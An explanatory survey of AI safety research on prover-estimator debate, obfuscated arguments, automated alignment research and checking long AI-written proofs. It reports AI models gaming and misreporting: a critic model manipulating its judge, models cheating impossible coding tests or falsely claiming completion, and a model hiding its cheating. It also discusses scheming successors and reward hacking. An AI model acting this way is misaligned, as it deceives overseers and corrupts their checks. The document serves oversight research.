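Another reader hoped that people could build obfuscated arguments only in special, recognisable circumstances. According to the reply, weak forms are common. For example, someone who is asked for the best design may offer one while suspecting that more work would find a better one. In most such cases, a critic with extra computing time can win by finding the improvement. Factoring is different because there is little partial progress between knowing nothing and finding a factor.

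### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol that does not require the honest debater to find the flaw in an argument. One debater, the prover, answers a question and breaks her argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability, and the prover has to show that he got one wrong. A flaw that nobody can find therefore works against the prover, whereas in earlier debates it worked against the opponent, who chose which subclaim to attack.

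The designers fix two numbers in advance. The depth, d, is the number of times the prover breaks down a claim. The stability constant, ρ, limits how sensitive her argument may be to small doubts, and it sets the stakes. With a depth of 3 and a constant of 4, the stake is 1/256 at the start, then 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 in the three rounds, and 1 at the end. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. A random draw with that probability produces "true" or "false". The prover earns 1/256 if it matches her answer.
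2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false. The outcome is 1 if the subclaims, marked this way, would establish the current claim, and 0 if they would not.
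5. If the prover said "too low", her reward is the outcome minus the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed. "About right" earns nothing.
6. The prover chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

After the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and step 5 applies again with that verdict as the outcome. The game is zero-sum between the prover and the estimator.

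Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can do better than guess which. The estimator says that one of the ten is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with his view that the main claim is false, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them with it. The subclaim she picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is too low by only 10 percentage points, or 1/q with q subclaims. If she hides another flaw the same way when she breaks that subclaim down, the error in the next round is at most 1/q², or one percentage point when q is ten.

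A prover cannot reliably gain even from the small error. If a person judged the chosen subclaim immediately, a prover who said "too low" would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, averaging zero. To do better, she would need some idea of where the flaw is.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who submits all the code for a task as one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say where, and the programmer most likely can't either. An estimator can give low probabilities to the programmer's claims that the parts work. The programmer then has to supply tests or other evidence that would make those doubts unreasonable.

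### How much a small doubt may matter

An estimator who can win by spreading doubt could also beat honest provers this way, so the protocol protects only provers whose arguments are stable. A breakdown of a claim has stability constant ρ if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the main claim by at most ρ × ε.

Suppose twenty trials support the claim that a drug works, and the claim fails only if at least five of them are wrong. An estimator gives each trial a 1% chance of being wrong. It casts the most doubt on the claim by assuming that errors come in groups of five. If there is a 4% chance that five trials, chosen at random, are wrong, and otherwise none are, then each trial has a 1% chance of being wrong. One percentage point of doubt about each trial becomes four points of doubt about the drug, so the stability constant is 4.

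If the claim failed whenever a single trial was wrong, the estimator could assume that no two trials are wrong at once. The same 1% doubt about each trial would then add up to 20% doubt about the drug, which is a stability constant of 20. Scientists who combine many studies run a similar check by dropping one study at a time to see whether their conclusion changes.

### What the theorem guarantees

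The corrected version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, dated July 2026, contains one guarantee for honest provers and another against dishonest ones. The first is completeness. If the prover knows the answer to every subclaim in her argument, and the argument is stable at every level, her expected payoff is at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator, however powerful. With a constant of 4 and a depth of 3, that is 1/4⁴, or 1/256.

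A dishonest estimator can't push her below this. Suppose, for example, that the main claim is true and he gives it only a 60% chance. This reduces her expected payoff in the opening step by 0.4/256, about 0.0016. She says his estimate is too low and presents her subclaims. If he now gives honest probabilities for these, they imply that the main claim is certain, and she earns 0.4/64, about 0.006.

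He can instead choose probabilities that still imply 60%. Because the constant is 4, an error of 0.4 in the main claim requires an error of at least 0.1 in some subclaim, and she picks that subclaim. To stay consistent for two more rounds, he needs an error of at least 0.025, then one of about 0.006. Finally, a person declares the remaining claim true at a stake of 1, and she again earns about 0.006. He has lost four times what he saved, whether he stops lying early or late, because the stakes grow as fast as his errors can shrink under stability.

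The second guarantee is soundness. For any fixed strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator who holds her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. In the example, a prover who is right 90% of the time can count on little more than 0.9/256, so she would do better by answering honestly whenever she has stable arguments. Soundness does not depend on stability. A dishonest prover can make her argument as fragile and as obscure as she likes without gaining by it.

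The proof relies on a way to give the estimator probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. The estimator may have no idea which subclaims are true, but on average over the training questions, the prover must be unable to find a pattern in his mistakes that she could exploit. This requirement is a precise substitute for the third condition, because a prover who can't locate the flaw can't show that a sensible spread of doubt over the subclaims is mistaken.

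The estimator's computation grows exponentially with q, because he must track every combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. The prover can therefore use only a few subclaims at a time. Depth also increases the computation. With a constant of 4, each extra level divides the guaranteed payoff by four. The margin η must shrink with it, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows with the square of the precision, so each level raises that bound at least sixteenfold.

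The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to obtain this estimator. It shows that an estimator of limited size exists by constructing one, repeatedly finding a way for the prover to tell the estimator's probabilities from the true answers and then correcting those probabilities. This requires knowing the true answers, but training would have to find an estimator without them. The researchers recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against an estimator that has adapted to it.

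An error in the definition of stability made the first preprint's main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the corrected paper. The original definition required small errors in the subclaims to produce an even smaller error in the main claim. The corrected theorem lets the error grow by a fixed factor, but the guaranteed payoff is smaller when the factor is large.

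### Sound arguments that lose

The protocol effectively rejects some true arguments. Suppose the designers set the constant to 4, but the honest prover's argument has twenty subclaims at every level and needs all of them to be true. A dishonest estimator can say that her true claim is certainly false and remain consistent with an error of only 1/20 in each subclaim at the first level, 1/400 at the second and 1/8,000 at the third. She ends the debate with a reward of 1/8,000 instead of the 1/256 she would have received for a stable argument. Setting the constant to 20 would restore the guarantee but lower the guaranteed reward to 1/160,000, which might be too small to detect among the random draws in training.

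Mathematical proofs usually have this structure, since one false step can undermine the conclusion, and so do many careful arguments outside mathematics. The estimator doesn't have to tell such an argument from an obfuscated one, because he can doubt both in the same way.

For this reason Barnes, who had reported the original problem, was not persuaded that the result should greatly change anyone's view of schemes that break arguments into parts. In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she praised the technical work but said that the protocol did not solve the examples she and Christiano had published. In her view, she and Christiano had asked how to tell some honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

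Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving also works, replied that the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem, unless they had already understood it as a loss of completeness. Both points are reasonable. Prover-estimator debate does much better than a judge who stays safe by rejecting everything, because it accepts stable arguments without anyone having to find the flaws in the others. But the arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano most were large, delicate and honest, and the theorem offers little assurance that such arguments will be accepted.

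One of the two remaining hopes Barnes described is that the problem rarely arises in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without ever seeing a translation counts against this hope, because the model may translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument for its translation that a person could follow.

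She also hopes for a protocol that can detect when the debaters would know where an argument's flaw was, if it had one. Mathematicians can often tell whether a lemma in a familiar field is flawed, but nobody can do the same for a range of possible factors. Such a protocol would let a judge trust some large and delicate arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects.

Irving agreed with Barnes and wanted more experiments with people. He thought most follow-up studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes favoured using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and requiring them to reach the right answer very reliably, rather than running large studies that look for a small average improvement. Pfau suggested showing debaters a textbook proof that the judge can't see and having them argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. Other correct proofs might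 not use the theorem, so the debaters would have to argue from a sense of which proof is natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

The guarantee also assumes that the two debaters have similar knowledge. When a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator might also need access to the prover's thoughts. A much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. Another reader asked about biased judges, such as people who find pleasant claims more probable. Irving conceded that systematic human errors can make the answer unsafe even if people judge every branch of an argument, so a protocol that only speeds up the judging would have the same problem.

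### Evidence that fails together

Collecting independent evidence is a natural way to make an argument stable. The first preprint included a theorem based on finding many independent pieces of evidence for every question a person would have to judge, then going with the majority. The researchers warned that a judge can't establish independence just by asking more questions of the same kind.

An August 2026 post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, analyzes the case where pieces of evidence share a hidden weakness. Suppose there are eleven pieces, each wrong 1% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that at least six are wrong is less than one in a billion. But if all eleven rely on one source that is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is also wrong 1% of the time. Adding more evidence from that source doesn't help, and testing any one piece shows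 only the expected 1% error rate.

Even a weak connection between pieces of evidence limits their combined value. By the post's calculation, if the errors of any two pieces have a correlation of only 0.01, any number of pieces is worth at most about 100 independent ones. The post suggests estimating correlations from past debates and not relying on the vote when they are too high, although a patient adversary could first build up a record of low correlations.

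The post's author does not work on debate and wrote that nobody who does had checked the argument. The basic example is correct, but the post is wrong to claim that the worst case is all eleven pieces failing together. Suppose the hidden weakness ruins only six of the eleven pieces, chosen at random each time. It could then occur 1.8% of the time with each piece wrong only 1% of the time, and a majority of the pieces would still be wrong whenever it occurred.

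The corrected paper no longer contains the majority-vote theorem, so the objection does not affect its stated guarantees. The objection still applies to any attempt to meet the stability requirement by gathering more evidence. A judge would have to accept that a majority of the pieces of evidence establishes the claim, and that could be false if the pieces share a single mistake.

### Training language models to debate

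*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models with the prover-estimator protocol from start to finish. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of up to several thousand words. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and stronger commercial models judged the final claims. Training updated the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to those verdicts, and updated the prover after every fifth batch to increase its reward.

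Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was usually negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage.

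Guan and Hou did not regard this as a refutation of the theory. They reasonably warned that an incentive to be honest does not guarantee that ordinary training will find the honest strategy. Their stronger suggestion, that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, goes beyond their evidence. The models were small and the debates shallow, and in 100 rounds of training the prover received only 20 updates. They also did not test deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not address the problem the protocol was meant to solve.

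Simpler forms of debate have given better results. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues its case to the judge. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate helped weaker judges more than consultancy did, but only judges above a certain level of ability.

In July 2026, another team described training runs on competition mathematics in which one model proposed a solution, a second criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The proposer's accuracy rose more than in consultancy, but less than when the team trained it directly on the correct answers. These results came from one run of each method. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, the methods' results were hard to distinguish.

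The critic, meanwhile, learned to manipulate the judge. It attacked every solution, correct or not, in harsh and emotional language. In the four-turn version, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then condemned it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The proposer still improved, apparently because correct solutions remained the most likely to be accepted.

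The team attributed this to the rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and let it speak last. An estimator in the 2025 protocol has less to gain from this tactic, because it supplies probabilities instead of a speech and loses reward if it assigns a low probability to a claim that the prover can defend. A judge who can be persuaded to give a wrong verdict on the final claim would still undermine the result.

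*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) describes a similar experiment in which another AI system, the judge, supplies the training reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward without doing the task as intended. In the debate version, the judge reads an exchange between Alice, the model that solved the task, and Bob, a critic, before deciding whether Alice was right. In the comparison version, the judge sees only Alice's solution. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer, so they don't need Bob to be honest as long as his criticism makes Alice's answers better.

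## AI-written alignment research, 2022–2026

Researchers designed debate to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. That work may come to include much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Mistakes in this research could spread, because developers would use its results to build the next generation of systems. Readers would also have to judge many arguments together, since deciding whether a system is safe may depend on hundreds of papers.

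### The plan and the case for it

In 2022, Jan Leike of OpenAI proposed that people build a "minimal viable product", an AI system good enough at alignment research to make faster progress than they could, instead of trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. Leike expected such a system to be easier to align than a general-purpose one because it would not need internet access, goals of its own or detailed knowledge of biology or human society. It could also be expensive to run, because it would not have to compete for customers.

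A year later, Leike and Ilya Sutskever were leading an OpenAI team built around this idea. As Filan described it in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent systems within four years. It planned to work out how to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

The plan works only if people can tell good research from bad. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Leike argued that they generally can, because evaluating work is easier than producing it. Football fans can see which team is winning even if they play badly themselves, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Companies spend far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and if those assessments were worthless, promotions and dismissals would be close to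 random.

Leike's example from research was NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that tested its own reviewing by comparing the decisions of different committees. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time.

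The 77% agreement is less impressive when compared with chance. NeurIPS usually accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that each committee rejected nearly half of the papers the other accepted. Reviewers clearly pick up something about quality in a few hours, but the experiment measured only whether they agreed, not whether the papers were right. Leike claimed only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

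He also argues that if people could not recognise good alignment research, a human researcher who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. The difficulty would then affect all alignment research, whether people or AI wrote it.

Leike also named cases where checking work can be harder than producing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Reviewing a program is harder if it might be dangerous and nobody can safely run it, so rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He accepted that optimising too hard for any measure of research quality will eventually produce research that "looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed", though he thought such measures could be useful for a while. As a safeguard, he proposed discarding any AI-written research that people could not rigorously evaluate.

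### Clients who do not know what to ask

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that outsourcing alignment research to AI would fail because of the people doing the outsourcing. Writing as johnswentworth in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compared them to a client who hires an expert. Most proposals try to improve the expert, for example by training it on more human feedback or by letting several copies work together. Wentworth expected the main bottleneck to be a client who does not know what she needs, what to ask or what is possible. A homeowner can see that her new lights work, but she won't ask about the thickness of the wires if she has never heard that thin ones can start a fire.

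One of Leike's examples came from mathematics. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems in the class NP have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. But NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the example can't show that alignment research is similar. Checking can be very hard outside NP. For example, making sure that someone else's program has no bugs at all may take as much work as writing a correct one.

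In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano was about whether solutions are generally easy to verify. If they are, as he took Christiano to believe, then delegation works in general. Wentworth's critics replied that people routinely succeed in delegating work they could not do themselves, and that checking can be easier than producing even when both are hard. Both replies are true, but neither helps with a property the client doesn't know to check. The system she receives can pass every test she knows how to run and still be unsafe in a way she never considered.

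A comment beneath *A minimal viable product for alignment* made a different objection. If developers select research that looks promising to reviewers, they also select research that fools reviewers. Only a small fraction of the proposals that look good are good, so a search for good-looking proposals may mostly find bad ones. Another reader answered that the same is true of human authors. That reply is right about the proportion of good proposals, but developers can train an AI system on a huge number of reviewers' verdicts, which gives it more practice at pleasing reviewers than any human author has had.

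*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* illustrates the worry with a 2021 argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano about how suddenly AI would take off. Observers were confused about which of them was right. AI-written research could leave its readers similarly confused, with reasonable points on every side and no way to settle the question.

### Research that experiments can test

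The dispute over evaluation and generation treats research as one thing, but some research is much easier to check than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided research according to how people can evaluate it:

- "Number-go-up" research tries to improve a single measurement, such as how accurately a model predicts text.
- Normal science, which for him includes mathematics, raises questions that experiments or formal methods can help answer, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data or a calculation is correct.
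- Conceptual research has to be judged before any such test is available, so people can only think about it and argue.

Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how it can be checked, not on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because people could evaluate it through its mathematics and predictions.

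People have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy, politics and predicting the future. Much alignment research is normal science. For example, one team trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that it kept cheating but hid it. Experiments on AI models are faster than most in biology or physics. Other alignment work is conceptual, such as identifying possible dangers, setting strategy and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

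Carlsmith proposed automating experimental alignment research first, then using it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research. Experimenters could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the system to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help.

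He also distinguished between examining a piece of work and examining the process that produced it. Readers trust a physics textbook partly because they know who wrote and reviewed it. People usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to get things right, but they may lack such evidence about an AI system. Studying how the system's behaviour generalises could provide some. If training it on physics problems of difficulty 1 also makes it reliable at difficulty 2, that is some evidence that it will be reliable on problems of difficulty 3, which nobody can grade.

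One reader objected that a system might have learned what looks good to people instead of what is good. People grade accurately at difficulties 1 and 2, so the system would give the same answers there in either case. Its answers would differ only at difficulty 3, so more tests at the lower levels can't show which it has learned.

Another objection was that a reader can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but has nothing to check if the system reports that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that companies face similar difficulties when they use AI to invent better models, and so have a strong incentive to overcome them. He had already noted, however, that the stakes differ, because a company can try again after a failed training run, while a mistake in a safety case might allow a disaster.

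Even if AI systems did only experimental work, someone would have to judge from the combined results whether a new system is safe. Carlsmith considered that task at least partly conceptual but was cautiously optimistic that people could do it well enough to reach the first automated alignment researchers without major conceptual advances.

### Confident and wrong

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving (2026), all at the UK AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic about that judgement. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that an automated research programme could lead its own staff to believe that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

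Bowkis and colleagues model the plan as a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Each agent works with people to study its successor, and their final product is an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the developers deploy the successor, which then helps to assess the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent is not scheming, which rules out sabotage at the start. They also set aside the possibility that the programme finds no way to align the next agent, because the developers would then know that they had failed.

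The remaining possibility is that an assessment is reassuring but wrong. The argument depends on tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise and fuzzy. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if people's judgements about it are systematically flawed.

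Alignment research includes at least three important tasks of this kind: working out what an experiment implies about the system developers want to deploy, combining many uncertain results into one estimate, and deciding which lines of research deserve more work. The first requires judgement because developers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They rely instead on substitutes such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how much these reveal. Tasks that look routine also involve smaller judgements. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up each test and how to interpret the result.

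Scientists have often misjudged such matters. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to abandon the idea. They were able to correct their mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, since developers could rely on a mistaken assessment and deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

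### Why AI errors might be harder to find

Human researchers make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those in AI-written research would be harder to find:

1. Developers train agents to win human approval. This discourages errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those that reviewers miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people would not make. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal its purpose to the model taking the test.
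3. Agents share weights, training methods and data, so their papers are more likely to be wrong in the same way.
4. Agents can produce much more research than people can. An assessment may then rely on so many papers that nobody can trace how they depend on each other, and reviewers may have to rush.
5. Aligning a superhuman system may require arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from vast amounts of data.

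These reasons differ in strength. The first has some experimental support from the 2024 prover-verifier games, in which a model's errors became subtler as it learned to convince its checker, although that training specifically rewarded convincing wrong answers. The second is weaker in the long run. Unfamiliar mistakes may surprise reviewers at first, but once someone notices a revealing file name, a text search can find other cases. The fifth concerns research that nobody has produced yet.

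Bowkis and colleagues also cite recent models' behaviour on coding tasks that testers had made impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have completed the task. These figures show that models often present failed work as successful when they cannot do what they were asked, but not that reviewers miss it, since the testers knew in advance that any success had to be false. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but predict that this will change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

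Automated research looks most reliable when it has a measurable target. One such target comes from work on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It measures how much of the gap in ability between the two the stronger model recovers. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% with perfect supervision but 80% under the weak model, the strong model has recovered two-thirds of the gap. AI agents have already worked on improving this figure. Anyone can check whether they succeeded, but the figure does not show whether the result would carry over to humans supervising a superhuman system.

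People currently design targets like this one. If agents begin to design them, reviewers could miss a flaw in a target, and every later project that worked toward that target would inherit the flaw. Each project could report its results accurately and still make no progress on alignment.

### Ten papers with a shared assumption

An assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that writes ten papers, each of which provides evidence that its successor isn't scheming. All ten might rely on the same mistaken theory of what drives an agent's behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures for this case.

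Suppose that before the papers appear, the successor is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the successor is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten such results multiply the odds of safety by 2^10, or 1,024. The chance of scheming falls from 50% to 1 in 1,025, about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the papers would be just as favourable for a scheming successor as for a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, more than ninety times as high as before.

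We can derive this figure by counting cases, starting with 10,240 with a safe successor and 10,240 with a scheming one, and assuming for simplicity that a safe successor always produces ten favourable papers. The theory is wrong in 1,024 of the scheming cases, and all of these produce favourable papers. It is right in the other 9,216, but about one in 1,024 of those, nine in total, produces favourable papers by chance. Altogether, 11,273 cases look safe, and 1,033 of them involve scheming.

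More papers based on the same theory would hardly help. With five papers the chance of scheming is about 11%, with ten it is 9.2%, and with any larger number it stays above 9%. Testing the theory would help much more. If the chance that the theory is wrong fell from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1.1%, which is still eleven times the figure for independent papers.

Some shared assumptions are easy to find, for example when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internals. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose that either exactly one of three papers is wrong or all three are, and that the four possibilities are equally likely. A reviewer who compared the papers in pairs would find no dependence, because in any pair the second is wrong half the time whether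 or not the first is. But all three are wrong 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% if they were independent.

The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not do so becomes unreliable at once.

An agent could pick out a few key papers so that reviewers had less to combine, but they would then have to trust its choice. The same problem of selective evidence arises in the work on heuristic arguments, though here the agent may choose badly without meaning to mislead. Bowkis and colleagues think it may help to draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which, as safety engineers sometimes do. Such a network can include only the connections that somebody has thought of.

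A cautious reviewer could always assume a 10% chance of some unknown shared failure. In the example, she would never put the chance of scheming below 9%, however many papers she received from the same programme. This would protect her from overconfidence, but she might never approve a safe system. Prover-estimator debate has a similar drawback, since some sound arguments lose.

### Two incomplete remedies

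If reviewers can't correct these errors, agents must learn to avoid them. Training directly on human ratings won't teach them to do so where the ratings are systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

One approach is to train agents on related tasks that people can grade, in the hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers may want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are easy to check. But if those tests do not measure honesty, the agent may learn only how models behave in such tests. The developers also cannot confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can grade the experiments the agent designs, which is the task they could not supervise in the first place.

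Some people in the industry expect training on a widening range of checkable tasks to produce good general judgement, and often cite how good models have become at writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly well, so human feedback is reliable there. They worry less about whether an agent will perform as well in real use as in training, because developers can keep training it on real cases. The field lacks either a theory that predicts how skills generalise or a better way to grade the difficult tasks.

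The other approach, scalable oversight, is meant to provide that better grading. It includes debate, iterated amplification and related methods that break a task into parts people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. First, some parts will still need difficult judgement. For example, a safety assessment might involve deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the system developers want to deploy. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. Breaking up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

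The second obstacle is recombining the parts. In the original form of debate, the parts form a deductive argument, so the conclusion follows if every part is true. In a safety assessment, each part gives a probability, and how to combine them depends on how the parts are related. Prover-estimator debate partly accounts for this, but 100 papers listed as separate subclaims would give the estimator about 10^30 combinations to track. The two debaters would probably also be copies of the same model, so both might overlook a shared assumption.

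The paper makes a strong case that existing methods have not solved the problem, but a weaker case that the problem will be severe. It does not estimate how often reviewers would miss serious errors, or how many more they would miss in AI-written work than in human work. Leike, whom the team thanked for reviewing the paper, had argued in 2022 that measures of progress need to be useful only for a while. Whether he or Bowkis and colleagues are right depends largely on how soon those measures stop working and whether anyone would notice.

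### How closely this resembles an obfuscated argument

The first condition for an obfuscated argument is that someone has independent grounds to think its conclusion is wrong. In the physics debates, the honest debater knew the right answer from other sources. Automated alignment research usually fails this condition because the safety assessment may be the best evidence anyone has about the new agent. If the deployed agent caused harm, that might provide independent grounds, but it could then be too late to use them.

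The second condition holds in some cases. One mistaken assumption of independence among thousands of sound results is a small flaw in a large argument, and checking random papers would not reveal it. But a bias that agents learned in training could affect a large share of their papers. A random check would then often select flawed papers, although the checker might not recognise the flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why reviewers are likely to miss errors, but they do not show that nobody could feasibly find them, which the third condition requires. The revealing file name is obvious once someone mentions it, and a researcher who doubted the shared theory could test it. Arguments that people cannot follow come closest to meeting this condition, but another AI system might still find their mistakes.

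The fourth condition fits best, because a flawed assessment would look sound to the people who had to act on it. In most respects, though, this is the neighbouring case, in which nobody suspects an ordinary mistake. The usual remedy is more checking, which would help less here if the new reader were another copy of the same model or a person who shared the other reviewers' biases.

The problem also lacks a precise statement like those in the formal models of debate. The definition of a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task does not specify how flawed human judgement has to be or how much work a reviewer can do, so no comparable theorem can be proved about it yet.

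### Experiments with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would supply the missing independent grounds. One would use tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot. Non-experts would supervise the AI agents with various kinds of help, and the experts' verdicts would show whether the help worked. Another would use research projects completed after an agent's training data ends. The agent would receive a project's notes, code and early documents and continue the work, and the experimenters would compare its conclusions with the project's actual conclusions.

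They also suggest testing directly whether agents can combine correlated evidence by having them predict sets of related events. Another proposal is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies. The agent would score well if a second agent could predict the original research's conclusions from those studies alone. People would have less to read and fewer dependencies to trace. But if all the original papers shared a mistake, the agent could get a perfect score by reproducing it in the new studies.

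In another proposed experiment, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, then a second team tries to find them with AI assistance. This would show which kinds of error escape which kinds of review. It would not test for obfuscated arguments, because the team that hid the errors would know where they were.

Completed projects offer a better test, because some agents will probably reach conclusions that the real results contradict, even though nobody planted a mistake. The agent and a group of experts could then search for the error, as in the experiment suggested earlier for separating skill from intractability. If they repeatedly failed to find the error in long pieces of research that other reviewers had accepted as sound, those pieces would be good candidates for obfuscated arguments outside debate.

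## Long AI-written proofs read by people, 2025–2026

A mathematical proof should be easier to check than alignment research, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. A reader with enough time could find any mistake by checking every line. But since 2025, AI systems have been writing proofs faster than people can read them, and some are more than 150 pages long. If obfuscated arguments exist outside debate, these proofs are a natural place to look for them.

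### What readers rely on

Mathematicians rarely verify every line of a long proof. A reader usually starts with the outline, to see which steps are new and which follow a familiar pattern. She skims the familiar ones and spends most of her time on the few places where the difficulty must be. She may try the argument on a simple example, or check whether it would also prove something known to be false. If the author has proved hard theorems before, she will probably trust his routine calculations.

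Journals add a review by expert referees, which can take years for long technical papers, as the mathematician Melissa Lee noted in an article republished by Information Age (2026). Small mistakes still get through. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) rewrote theorems from 50 papers in that journal, one of the most respected in the field, in a language a computer can check, then used AI systems to look for discrepancies. In seven of the papers, the theorem was false as stated because an assumption was missing, usually a trivial one.

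An AI-written proof weakens several of the signals that readers use to judge a proof, most obviously the author's record. After OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in October 2026, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A long proof used to mean that someone had spent months on it and had many chances to notice a problem, but a model can write a hundred pages in hours. Citations show which steps other people have already examined, but *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) found that some of OpenAI's manuscripts repeated earlier ideas without citing them. Readers can still recognise familiar techniques, but a model can copy the form of a known argument where it doesn't work.

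### A familiar proof in the wrong place

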